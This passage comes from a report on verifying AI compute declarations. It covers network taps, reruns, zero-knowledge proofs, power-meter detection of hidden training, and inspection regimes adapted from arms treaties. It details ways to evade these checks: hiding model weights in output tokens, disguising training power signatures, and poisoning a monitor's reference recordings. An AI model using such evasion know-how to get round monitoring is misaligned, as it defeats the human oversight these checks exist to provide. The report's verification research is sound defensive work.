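Later, the verifier picks a stored hash and challenges the operator to explain it. The operator sends the original prompts and answers to a checking facility, which reruns the model, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. If the hashes match, the declared work accounts for that traffic. The verifier never sees the customers' text or the model.

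Each side can check the equipment without trusting the other's processors. A passive optical splitter divides the light in a fibre into two copies without computing anything. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave. The verifier uses another splitter to confirm that the operator's equipment hasn't changed the hashes. Optical isolators prevent either side from interfering with the other's copy.

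The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite the packets. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the outcome.

The sampling formula from chip counting also applies to challenges. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of exposing at least one. But 0.1% of a large site's traffic is a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs could send out 1,260 petabytes a year in a deliberately wasteful format. A 1-terabyte model would be less than a millionth of that, so the verifier would need about 3.8 million challenges for a 95% chance of catching a single copy leaving the site.

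That many challenges may be feasible. If each covers 150 tokens, they total about 570 million tokens, which one GPU could generate in just over three days at the paper's rate of 2,000 per second. The facility would also have to process the text before each sampled passage. Even if that made the work a hundred times larger, 100 GPUs could finish it in the same time.

Storage wouldn't be a major obstacle either. Drives for the operator's 1,260 petabytes would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need at most 200 petabytes for hashes.

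The design is a specification, and nobody has yet tested it in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while the 100,000-GPU site would send out around 320,000. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, mostly from parts already on sale. Their specification leaves out:

- the procedure for rerunning the work;
- checks on whether the declared work obeys the rules;
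- the physical monitoring needed to rule out any other way of getting data out;
- traffic between chips inside the site;
- limits on hidden messages entering the site;
- the search for undeclared sites.

The design mainly covers inference for outside customers. It would hinder copying a forbidden model's weights to another country, but the operator could still train the model and use it inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues say that taps on the internal network could capture some of the numbers that chips exchange as they compute, and they plan to publish a separate study of this.

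### Reruns that don't match exactly

Rerunning a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier has to choose segments to rerun. The operator of the example site declared 120 million chip-hours of training. Suppose its checkpoints divide the run into 10,000 segments, and 1% of them are false. Rerunning 299 random segments gives a 95% chance of including a false one, but it takes 3.6 million chip-hours, or five months on 1,000 chips.

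With 100,000 segments, the same number of reruns would take only 15 days, but the operator would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. If each takes 7 terabytes, the total would grow from 70 petabytes to 700.

An honest rerun may still give a slightly different answer, because chips round numbers as they go and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. In training, each step starts from the previous result, so the differences build up.

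Proof of learning therefore accepts a segment if

distance between the declared weights and the rerun weights < ε

where ε is a tolerance based on the usual hardware noise and the number of steps. If ε is too small, honest operators will fail, and if it is too large, a dishonest one has room to alter the work. Short segments allow a smaller tolerance because the differences have less time to grow.

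Researchers who study inference set an acceptable false-alarm rate, then measure how much information a cheating operator could still hide. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the verifier first has to reproduce those choices. Cankaya and colleagues cite a test by Rinberg and colleagues on a model with 30 billion parameters. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 17.

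At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days, and the example site would need just under five. More challenges wouldn't prevent this, because the answers carrying the model would fall within the tolerance. This is the largest weakness that Cankaya and colleagues find in their own design.

The verifier also has to expect false alarms. If the rate of one in 10,000 applied to each challenge, an honest operator would have a 27% chance of failing at least one of 3,200 challenges. A single failure should therefore lead to more tests rather than an accusation.

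It would be better to remove the variation. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. Operators would have to record these details for each job. DeepSeek has published software that gives the same results however its system groups requests, apparently with little loss of speed. A training segment is harder to repeat exactly, because a site with 1,000 chips would divide the additions differently from one with 100,000.

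The reruns must happen somewhere that protects both sides. Shavit suggests a "trusted cluster" with no connection to outside networks. The operator would load its data there, and the cluster would report only whether the checks succeeded.

The United States and China may struggle to agree on chips that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the facility could instead use the same type of chip as the operator, with taps around it to control what gets out, or imitate the chip's behaviour in software. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, gives a first outline of a complete system and invites criticism before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

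### A mathematical proof instead of a rerun

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's researchers built it with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

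The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. After answering a request, the provider generates a zero-knowledge proof, a file showing that those weights produce the reply from the prompt. Anyone with the commitment, prompt and reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

Checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 grids of numbers in the usual way takes 10^12 multiplications. To check a claimed answer, a verifier can multiply the second grid by a random column of numbers, multiply the first grid by the result, and compare this with the claimed answer multiplied by the same column. This takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications, and a wrong answer will almost never pass. Zero-knowledge proofs use more elaborate random checks to cover a whole computation and keep the weights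 secret.

Such checks require exact equality, so rounding is a problem. FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while providers normally use arithmetic that rounds. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. A provider would have to run the whole-number version for customers or accept a looser test that proves less.

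Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check.

Generating proofs with FlashProve takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for running models. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds. The start-up Attestable reports speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code. The company calls its benchmarks alpha results,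 according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

The example site doesn't have enough chips to prove all of its declared inference. It declared 126 trillion tokens in a quarter, which would take about 318 million chip-hours to prove at FlashProve's speed, and the whole site has only 216 million chip-hours in that time. Proving a random 1% would take about 3.2 million chip-hours at that speed, but probably several times more in practice, because the site's main model has about six times as many active parameters as Maverick. The operator would also have to commit to its answers, perhaps through hashes from network taps, before learning which ones the verifier had chosen.

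FlashProve can't yet do even this for ordinary conversations, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and works only with mixture-of-experts models. Each proof covers only the tokens selected for checking. The verifier also needs independent confirmation that the published commitment belongs to the declared model. Anthropic has mathematically verified the protocol's security properties, but this doesn't automatically cover the fast program that checks proofs. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes to generate could leak information about the weights.

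FlashProve relies on fixed weights, so it doesn't cover training. Committing to a model takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment then lasts for around 16 million requests. Training changes the weights at every step, perhaps once a second, so each step would need a new commitment. The proof would also have to cover the backward pass and the weight update, which inference doesn't include.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), Anthropic suggests that proofs could help regulators and auditors check a company's promises, such as a promise to set aside a certain amount of computing capacity. In a compute balance, proofs could stop an operator from declaring inference it never ran to fill a gap. But they cover only the work the operator declares, so it could supply valid proofs for every reply while training a forbidden model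 on other chips.

### When the operator designed the chip

Some chips can already produce evidence about their own work. In confidential computing, the chip isolates and encrypts a job and signs a report on the code it loaded. The verifier compares this report with the hash of the approved code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips include this technology, which can already support claims about less sensitive computations on a limited scale. Supporting claims about the most sensitive work would require serious investment in data-centre security.

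Shavit warns that an operator's unlimited physical access to its chips is enough to defeat these protections. He expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Other researchers have proposed a component that monitors traffic to the chip's memory, or a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip. Like a seal, an enclosure could work with any make of chip but would complicate repairs.

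As with location checks, developers that design their own chips could keep copies of the signing keys. They also control the firmware that would log the weights, and they would tell the verifier what a correct report looks like, so they could make a false report pass the check.

Shavit recognises that a chipmaker and an operator might collude but doesn't claim to solve the problem. He recommends publishing the design of the chip's security component so that outsiders can look for hidden weaknesses. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one such design, Caliptra. The verifier would still have to confirm that the factory built what the design shows. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single method is enough to confirm this against a highly capable adversary.

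Recomputation is also harder when the operator designs its own chips, because the checking facility may need those chips to get the same results. A verifier could take TPUs at random from another company that uses them, which would make it harder for Google to supply specially prepared ones. It could do the same with Ascend chips from other Chinese companies, but those companies answer to the same government as Huawei. A mathematical proof avoids this problem, since its validity doesn't depend on which chip produced it.

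### Trust, cost, secrecy and readiness

Interest in these methods is growing. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and related methods, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. The methods differ most in what the verifier has to trust:

| Method | Trust needed | Main cost | What the verifier learns | Readiness |
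|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip snapshots | The firmware and keys, backed by physical inspection | Short pauses, stored checkpoints and inspectors | Hashes and serial numbers | Design from 2023 with open problems |
| Recomputation | The checking facility, or taps around it | The sampled work and stored data | Whether the work matches and obeys the rules | Closer for inference than for training |
| Network taps | Physical control of every way out of the site | Storage, at under 1% of the site's cost | Hashes | Specification |
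| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, the checking software and the source of the commitment | 70 to 95 times the GPU time | The prompt, the reply and the model's architecture | Research prototype, inference only |
| Confidential computing | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Security against physical attacks | A signed report on the code | On sale, but limited in scale |

At the example site, a verifier could reasonably start by tapping the outside links and rerunning randomly chosen records, because neither requires trusting the operator's chips. These checks would test the declared inference and make it harder to copy a forbidden model out of the site, but they would not reveal a hidden run whose results stayed in the building. Chip snapshots could reveal such a run, but if the operator designed the chips, the verifier would have to trust the operator's own firmware to take the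 snapshots.

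## Detecting training from electricity use

A power meter doesn't rely on the operator's firmware. The verifier can own the meter, attach it to a supply cable and seal it, no matter who designed the chips. The readings also include the electricity used by undeclared work, even if the results of that work never leave the building.

Power helps analysts estimate how many chips a hidden site might hold, but at a known site it is a poor guide to how much computing took place. A chip's power is roughly

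power = operations per second × energy per operation + overhead

and a meter measures only the total. The energy per operation depends on how the chip does the work, so a little costly computing can draw the same power as a lot of cheap computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden computing a power record would fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 1.16 times the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because some formats run faster than others.) When they gave the verifier much more access, including the right to rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059. At the example site, even that would leave room for up to 4.6 × 10^25 operations in a quarter, more than four times the EU threshold.

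A verifier can instead examine how power use changes from moment to moment, which reveals more about the kind of work than the amount. Four studies tested versions of this idea in 2026.

### Why training has a rhythm

When a cluster trains a model, its chips alternate between calculating corrections to the weights and exchanging them. They draw close to full power while they calculate, and most draw less while they wait for the exchange to finish. Because they all wait at the same time, the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

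Sources disagree about the size of the fall. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, while Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a typical fall of about 30%. At 700 watts each, the example site's chips draw 70 megawatts, so even a 30% fall would be 21 megawatts. Grid engineers already worry about swings this large. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts them at tens of megawatts per data centre, repeating between 0.2 and 3 times a second. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a slightly different pattern, in which power spikes briefly during the exchange before it drops. Both patterns repeat at every step, which gives a detector the repetition it needs.

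Inference draws power less regularly than training. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes how a chip that answers users' questions switches rapidly between processing prompts, generating tokens (which takes less power) and idling. Requests arrive at irregular times and differ in length, and servers don't have to wait for each other to finish. The power use of a whole site therefore fluctuates without a regular pattern.

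### Recognising training

One approach is to show a program labelled examples of training and other work until it can tell them apart. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, did this with readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

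That rate is high for a large site. The example site's declared inference would occupy about 32,000 chips on average, and the classifier would wrongly flag roughly 1,000 of them at any moment. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more training. The readings also come from the operator's own chips. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their result holds only if hardware prevents the operator from forging the readings, and that they tested only Nvidia chips, at most eight at a time. For a developer with self-designed chips, the method therefore has the same weakness as chip snapshots.

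In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 to record changes in its current from outside the chip. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 language models in training and inference, along with 25 other workloads such as sorting numbers or sitting idle. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The weight update at the end of a training step, when the chip's activity briefly becomes quieter, was the easiest moment to recognise.

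The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 readings a second. The number of probes is a bigger obstacle than reading speed, since the example site would need 100,000 of them to copy this design.

A meter on the supply to a whole building would be much cheaper to install, but it would measure only the combined power of thousands of chips. Measurements from large sites are proprietary, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a large site, using Ko and Zhu's model of training and its own model of inference. One main job used 90% of the computing power, and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to decide whether the main job was training or inference.

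A simple search for one fixed frequency doesn't work well, because each step waits for the slowest chip and the rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second slices.
2. Calculate how strong each frequency is in each slice.
3. Find the strongest path through the slices that changes frequency only gradually.
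4. Raise an alarm if that path is stronger than 99% of the paths found in simulated records without a main training job.

At this 1% false-alarm rate, the detector recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. A search for a fixed frequency found 98% with no drift and 23% with moderate drift.

A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a full cycle removes most of the rhythm. For the same reason, a monthly electricity bill can't be used to detect training this way.

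The example site would be harder to monitor than the simulated one. It declares more than half of its chip-hours as training, so a meter at the main supply would record a training rhythm most of the time. The 4,600 chips that could account for its unexplained hours make up less than 5% of the site, and the smallest share that Kimpson and colleagues tested was 20%. The verifier would need separate meters on the rows of servers that the operator declares as inference. Twenty meters would cover the whole site, with 5,000 chips on each. A hidden run on 4,600 chips would draw most of the power measured by one of them, but only if those chips were all in the same part of the building.

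### Recognising departures from declared work

The other approach needs no examples of training. The verifier records the power or current of each permitted job and later looks for anything that doesn't match. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200, also with a current probe. The permitted jobs were processing prompts, generating tokens and idling, all with a small, 168-million-parameter language model.

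Kimpson hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes within periods of declared inference. The check compared overlapping five-second windows of current with its reference recordings, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unusual. It caught all 188 complete episodes, typically within three seconds of the first training step. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as caught only where the check was mostly quiet between episodes.

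The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes. The check raised none in those 29 minutes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about six an hour when the chip is busy. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours, a good result for a single chip, would come to about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. A verifier would need to see longer or repeated departures before investigating.

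The two approaches fail in different circumstances:

| | Recognising training | Recognising departures |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Training and other work, with as many disguises as possible | Every permitted job |
| A new disguise | May pass until researchers add examples of it | Causes an alarm unless it resembles permitted work |
| A new permitted job | May look like training | Causes an alarm until the verifier records it |
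| Meaning of an alarm | The work resembles training | The work doesn't match the declaration |
| Main weakness | Examples from one chip or job may not suit another | The operator may corrupt the reference recordings |

In Kimpson's direct comparison, a classifier trained on examples from the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 29 minutes of inference. This test favoured the classifier, because a real verifier might have to collect its examples on other chips. Kimpson also applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One wrongly labelled all the prompt processing as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden runs. Both studies used an H200, so these failures can't be due to a difference in chip model.

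This is a strong argument for checking for departures from declared work at a developer's own site, where the verifier may have no similar chips to learn from. The approach would suit an operator with a few stable products better than a research site, where engineers try new programs every day. Kimpson didn't test how quickly the reference library would grow as more jobs were permitted. The approach also requires an agreement that the operator must declare all its work, because the check will flag a weather simulation as readily as a forbidden training run. In Kimpson's test, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work.

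### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's check uses two sets of recordings of permitted work. The program learns from the first set what permitted work looks like, so that it can score how unusual a new window is. The alarm threshold is the score that only 5% of the windows in the second set exceed.

If the verifier leaves a permitted job out of both sets, the failure is obvious. In one test, Kimpson used only recordings of token generation, and the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

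The check can also fail silently, which is more dangerous, if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the second set of recordings. Training gets high scores, so once it makes up about 5% of the set, the threshold rises to the level of those scores. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of permitted work, the check stopped detecting one of the hidden runs. It also raised fewer alarms on permitted work, so the monitor would have seemed to be working better.

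The check also fails silently if the first set of recordings includes training, because the program learns to treat training as normal. An honest mistake can have a similar effect. When Kimpson included idle time in the second set but not the first, the high scores for idling raised the threshold, and the check missed all 188 episodes.

The verifier can look for such faults with a control test, by deliberately running some training on the monitored chip to see whether the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the mistake with idle time, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the windows in a control run. But it would not have exposed the 18 added windows, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The hidden run it missed had scores closer to those of permitted work. A control test only shows whether the monitor can detect hidden work that is at least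 as unusual as the control. The verifier should therefore include controls that are hard to distinguish from permitted work, though it can't know whether an operator has found training that is even harder to distinguish.

It is better to prevent corruption. Inspectors could watch the recordings being made and rerun some of the work afterwards to confirm that it was what the operator declared. They should also spread the recordings over several days, because a short reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of token generation on other days. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is establishing that the template came from a genuine warhead.

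Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own hardware so that the operator can't corrupt them. The verifier's chips must then behave like the operator's. If the operator designs its own chips, the verifier would first have to obtain some that the operator hadn't specially prepared.

### What disguise costs

An operator that knows about the monitoring can change how it trains to make its power use look more like inference. Researchers have tested several disguises, and the best ones considerably reduce detection:

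| Study | Detection of the hardest disguise | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 43% | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Between 34% and 69% of training speed |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham (simulation) | 27% of five-minute records, but at least 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computing for the same result |

The detection rates in the first two studies are for disguises that were not in the classifier's training examples. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier on them. Each time, retraining raised detection of the known disguises to 100%, but new disguises in the next round initially worked. Disguises on several chips at once were much less successful than those on one chip, with the classifier catching at least 99.6% of the multi-chip disguises. This is encouraging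 because any large training run needs many chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods. Their classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings from three of the methods. To catch the fourth, they added a rule that looks for the brief drop in electricity use when the chip updates the weights. They set the rule's threshold to cause no extra false alarms on their own ordinary recordings, so it would probably cause some on new ones. The four methods slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same amount of training.

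In the simulation, continuous monitoring made up for weak detection in any single record. A day contains 288 five-minute records, so a 1% false-alarm rate per record would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over time and flagged a site only when the combined evidence was strong, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole day. This caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't build up over time, so this test would probably never have detected them, even with longer monitoring.

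The extra computing needed to disguise a training run can make it easier to detect with other checks. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours at the example site. With the 93% more computing needed to disguise it, the run would take 13.4 million, or 6.2% of the site's quarterly capacity. In the compute balance, a verifier with good measurements of inference would investigate gaps above about 9 million chip-hours, so it would miss the ordinary run but notice the disguised one. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the disguise would add only about 0.6 million chip-hours, and the verifier would still miss the run.

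The 93% figure comes from training a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading models. The figure fell to 81% when Kimpson and colleagues adjusted the training settings to suit the disguise. It could be lower for a large developer with more skill and a bigger budget. Kimpson's study of departures doesn't provide such a figure either, because its disguises were not designed to defeat that check.

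### Harmless loads that resemble training

A rhythm in power use doesn't prove that anyone is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't produce a trained model, and three classifiers each labelled every load as training at least 97% of the time. The loads included a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and a power controller that switched back and forth. The controller is a realistic concern because a real A100 GPU showed a similar cycle about every two to three seconds. Servers that only process prompts, or that work through a large batch of questions overnight, may also show a rhythm like that of training.

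One of the five loads ran all the training calculations and then threw away the updated weights. Its power use matched that of real training, so no better meter could tell the two apart. An alarm should therefore lead to questions, a check of the scheduler logs and perhaps a rerun of the declared work.

Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of frequencies that their own instruments produce, and a verifier could keep a similar list for each site. To make one, it would need access to the equipment and a period when it could be sure that nobody was training.

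### What a field trial would need to show

No published study has tested these methods at a large AI site. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, as did Kimpson and colleagues, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight. The site-level results come from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

A verifier at a developer's site would first need to establish whether the rhythm reaches the meter. The simulation assumed that power supplies and cables pass it on unchanged. But operators may install batteries or other equipment to smooth out swings for the grid's benefit, as *EasyRider* proposes, and a meter on the grid side of that equipment might record an almost flat load. The verifier would then have to place its meter between the equipment and the chips. The detector also searched only for rhythms between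 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, a narrower range than the 0.2 to 3 that grid researchers report.

A trial should include periods when several jobs run at once. If the power use of 16 equal jobs rises and falls independently, the swings partly cancel, so the total swing is only about four times that of one job, although the average power is 16 times as high. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) questions whether jobs that share a power limit stay independent. If they synchronize, their combined rhythm would be easier to detect, but the jobs might be harder to count.

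The false alarm rate will take the longest to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a meter raises fewer than one false alarm every 90 days, the verifier would need about 270 days of permitted work with no alarms. Twenty meters could collect that much data in two weeks if their errors were independent. At one false alarm per meter every 90 days, they could still produce up to 20 a quarter, which inspectors could probably investigate. The test should cover software updates, repairs and quiet periods as well as normal business.

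The detection method needs a blind test, in which a separate team runs hidden training at times unknown to the people monitoring the meters. If the monitors caught all of 59 randomly timed runs, the verifier could be 95% confident of a detection rate of at least 95% for runs of that kind. Some runs should be as small as the 4,600-chip one. The team should also be free to study the detector and adapt its disguises, because catching ordinary training alone would be little evidence that the monitors could catch a determined operator.

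The developer will also want evidence that the meters don't reveal its secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used electrical and magnetic signals from chips to recover a model's structure, and in some cases its weights. A meter that takes a few readings a second for thousands of chips should reveal much less than a fast probe on each chip. A trial could test this by asking a separate team to extract what it can from the recordings. If the site uses chips the developer designed, the verifier would have to repeat the whole trial on those chips, because all the chip measurements so far come from Nvidia hardware.

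## Inspecting a developer's own site

A meter or a seal is useful only if inspectors can install it and come back to check it. When a meter raises an alarm, they may also have to look at the machines themselves. An agreement therefore has to settle when inspectors can visit, how much warning the operator gets and what they can see. It would need four kinds of visit:

| Visit | Purpose | Notice | Trigger | Access |
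|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Confirm the first declaration and install equipment | Weeks | A new declaration | Every room on the site |
| Routine | Check updates, read meters and replace seals | About a week | The calendar | Agreed points and a random sample of racks |
| Short-notice | Catch changes between routine visits | A day or less | The verifier's choice, up to a yearly quota | Any part of a declared site |
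| Challenge | Settle a particular suspicion | About 12 hours | A state's request, a tip or an alarm | Any building, declared or not, but only what bears on the suspicion |

No AI agreement sets such notice periods yet, and these are roughly adapted from nuclear, missile and chemical weapons rules. Weeks of notice before the baseline visit would let an operator with 110,000 chips move out the 10,000 it hadn't declared. But if it brought them back, inspectors could find them on a short-notice visit.

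### Lessons from the missile treaties

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required the two sides to exchange data before they inspected each other. Inspections then confirmed the data, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, each side updated its figures 30 days after the treaty took effect, and baseline inspections ran from day 45 to day 165. After that, each side could make up to 15 visits a year to check updated data or suspect sites, 10 to count the warheads on missiles, and 3 to confirm that closed facilities were still closed.

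Inspectors announced that they were coming but, to preserve surprise, named the site only after they had landed. This works if a country has many declared sites. If the example site were the only one, the team's arrival at the airport would reveal the destination, so the verifier would need inspectors who already lived nearby.

Two of START I's rules would be too weak for AI chips. Inspectors had up to 60 days to visit a new facility after the other side reported it, but the example site can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors should therefore make the baseline visit before the operator switches on a new hall. Suspect-site inspections covered only facilities on an agreed list, so a similar rule would not let inspectors into the hidden warehouse.

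New START, which replaced the earlier arrangements in 2011, allowed 18 inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these were for 35 Russian sites, while START I allowed 28 for 70 sites in four countries. Annual inspections per site therefore rose from 0.40 to 0.51. The center quotes Admiral Mullen's claim that the rate almost doubled. This is right only if each of the ten inspections at bases with deployed missiles and bombers counts as two, because it checked data that used to take two inspections.

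Even at New START's inspection rate, an average site would have only about a 13% chance of a visit in any 90-day period. That may be enough for missiles, which a country usually keeps for many years, but a forbidden training run can finish in 90 days. If visits came at random times, each site would need nearly three a year for a 50% chance of a visit during such a run, and twelve a year for a 95% chance.

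Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to Wasil and colleagues' study of earlier agreements. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, reports that the United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legally binding limits on the US and Russian arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

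On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

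Russia's suspension shows that a right to inspect is of little use once the host refuses to honour it. An AI agreement could at least specify in advance how soon a refusal counts as a breach. The deadline would have to be days rather than months, because the operator could keep training while diplomats argued.

An agreement also has to say who the inspectors are. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, written for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties provided for the two sides to inspect each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties provided for an institution's inspectors only 47.4% of the time. These figures don't measure how well the arrangements worked. They suggest that in an agreement led by the United States and China, each country would want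 its own people present, even if an international body ran the visit.

### A baseline visit to the example site

Suppose the site has five halls, each with 625 racks. Each rack holds four servers, and each server holds eight chips, for a total of 100,000 chips. Inspectors arrive with the operator's declaration and work through the site in seven steps.

**Floor plan.** Inspectors measure the building inside and out and compare the results with the plan. This takes only ordinary tools. Under START, the U.S. State Department's *Annex 8 Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allotted each American team five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones. An extra 10,000 chips would fill about 313 racks and, at 2.5 square metres per rack including the aisle, take up about 780 square metres. A hidden room of that size would be hard to miss. Measuring won't reveal extra machines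 in rooms that are on the plan.

**Racks.** Inspectors then count the racks in each hall. The operator could defeat this count by putting a fifth server into 1,250 of the 3,125 declared racks, which would hold all 10,000 extra chips. Inspectors should therefore open some racks. If 40% were overfilled, opening six at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one overfilled rack. Inspectors should also seal the doors of each hall after counting it. Otherwise the operator could cover a shortage by moving servers overnight from a counted hall to an uncounted one. Forty servers hold 320 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

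Inspectors check a sample of serial numbers in both directions, from the list to the racks and from the racks to the list. In a summary of Shavit's scheme, Curtis and Wyckoff add that inspectors can compare the sampled chips with sellers' records to find any that the operator acquired covertly. For self-designed chips, the nearest substitute is the contract manufacturer's records. Wasil and colleagues want inspections to confirm a site's total computing power. A correct chip count is misleading if the chips are faster than declared, so inspectors should also run a test program on a few of them. However, an operator that wrote the firmware could slow the chips down during the test.

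**Links between buildings.** Inspectors follow every data cable to the point where it leaves the hall. They can estimate a fibre's length by sending a pulse of light down it and timing the reflection. A fibre that supposedly ends in the next building, 200 metres away, should return the pulse in about 2 microseconds. If the reflection takes 20 microseconds, the fibre is about 2 kilometres long and the operator has to explain where it goes. This step would expose an undeclared annexe with its own cable, but not a distant site that communicates over an ordinary internet connection or an employee who carries a model out on a drive.

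**Seals, cameras and meters.** If sealing a rack takes five minutes, ten inspectors need about 26 hours to seal all 3,125. Each seal should carry its own number, as the IAEA's do, so that the operator can't replace a broken one unnoticed. If 10,000 extra chips were running, they would add about 14 megawatts, a tenth of the site's declared power, and the new meters could reveal them. But the operator could switch the extra chips off until the team had left. Seals and cameras provide evidence only about what happens after inspectors install them.

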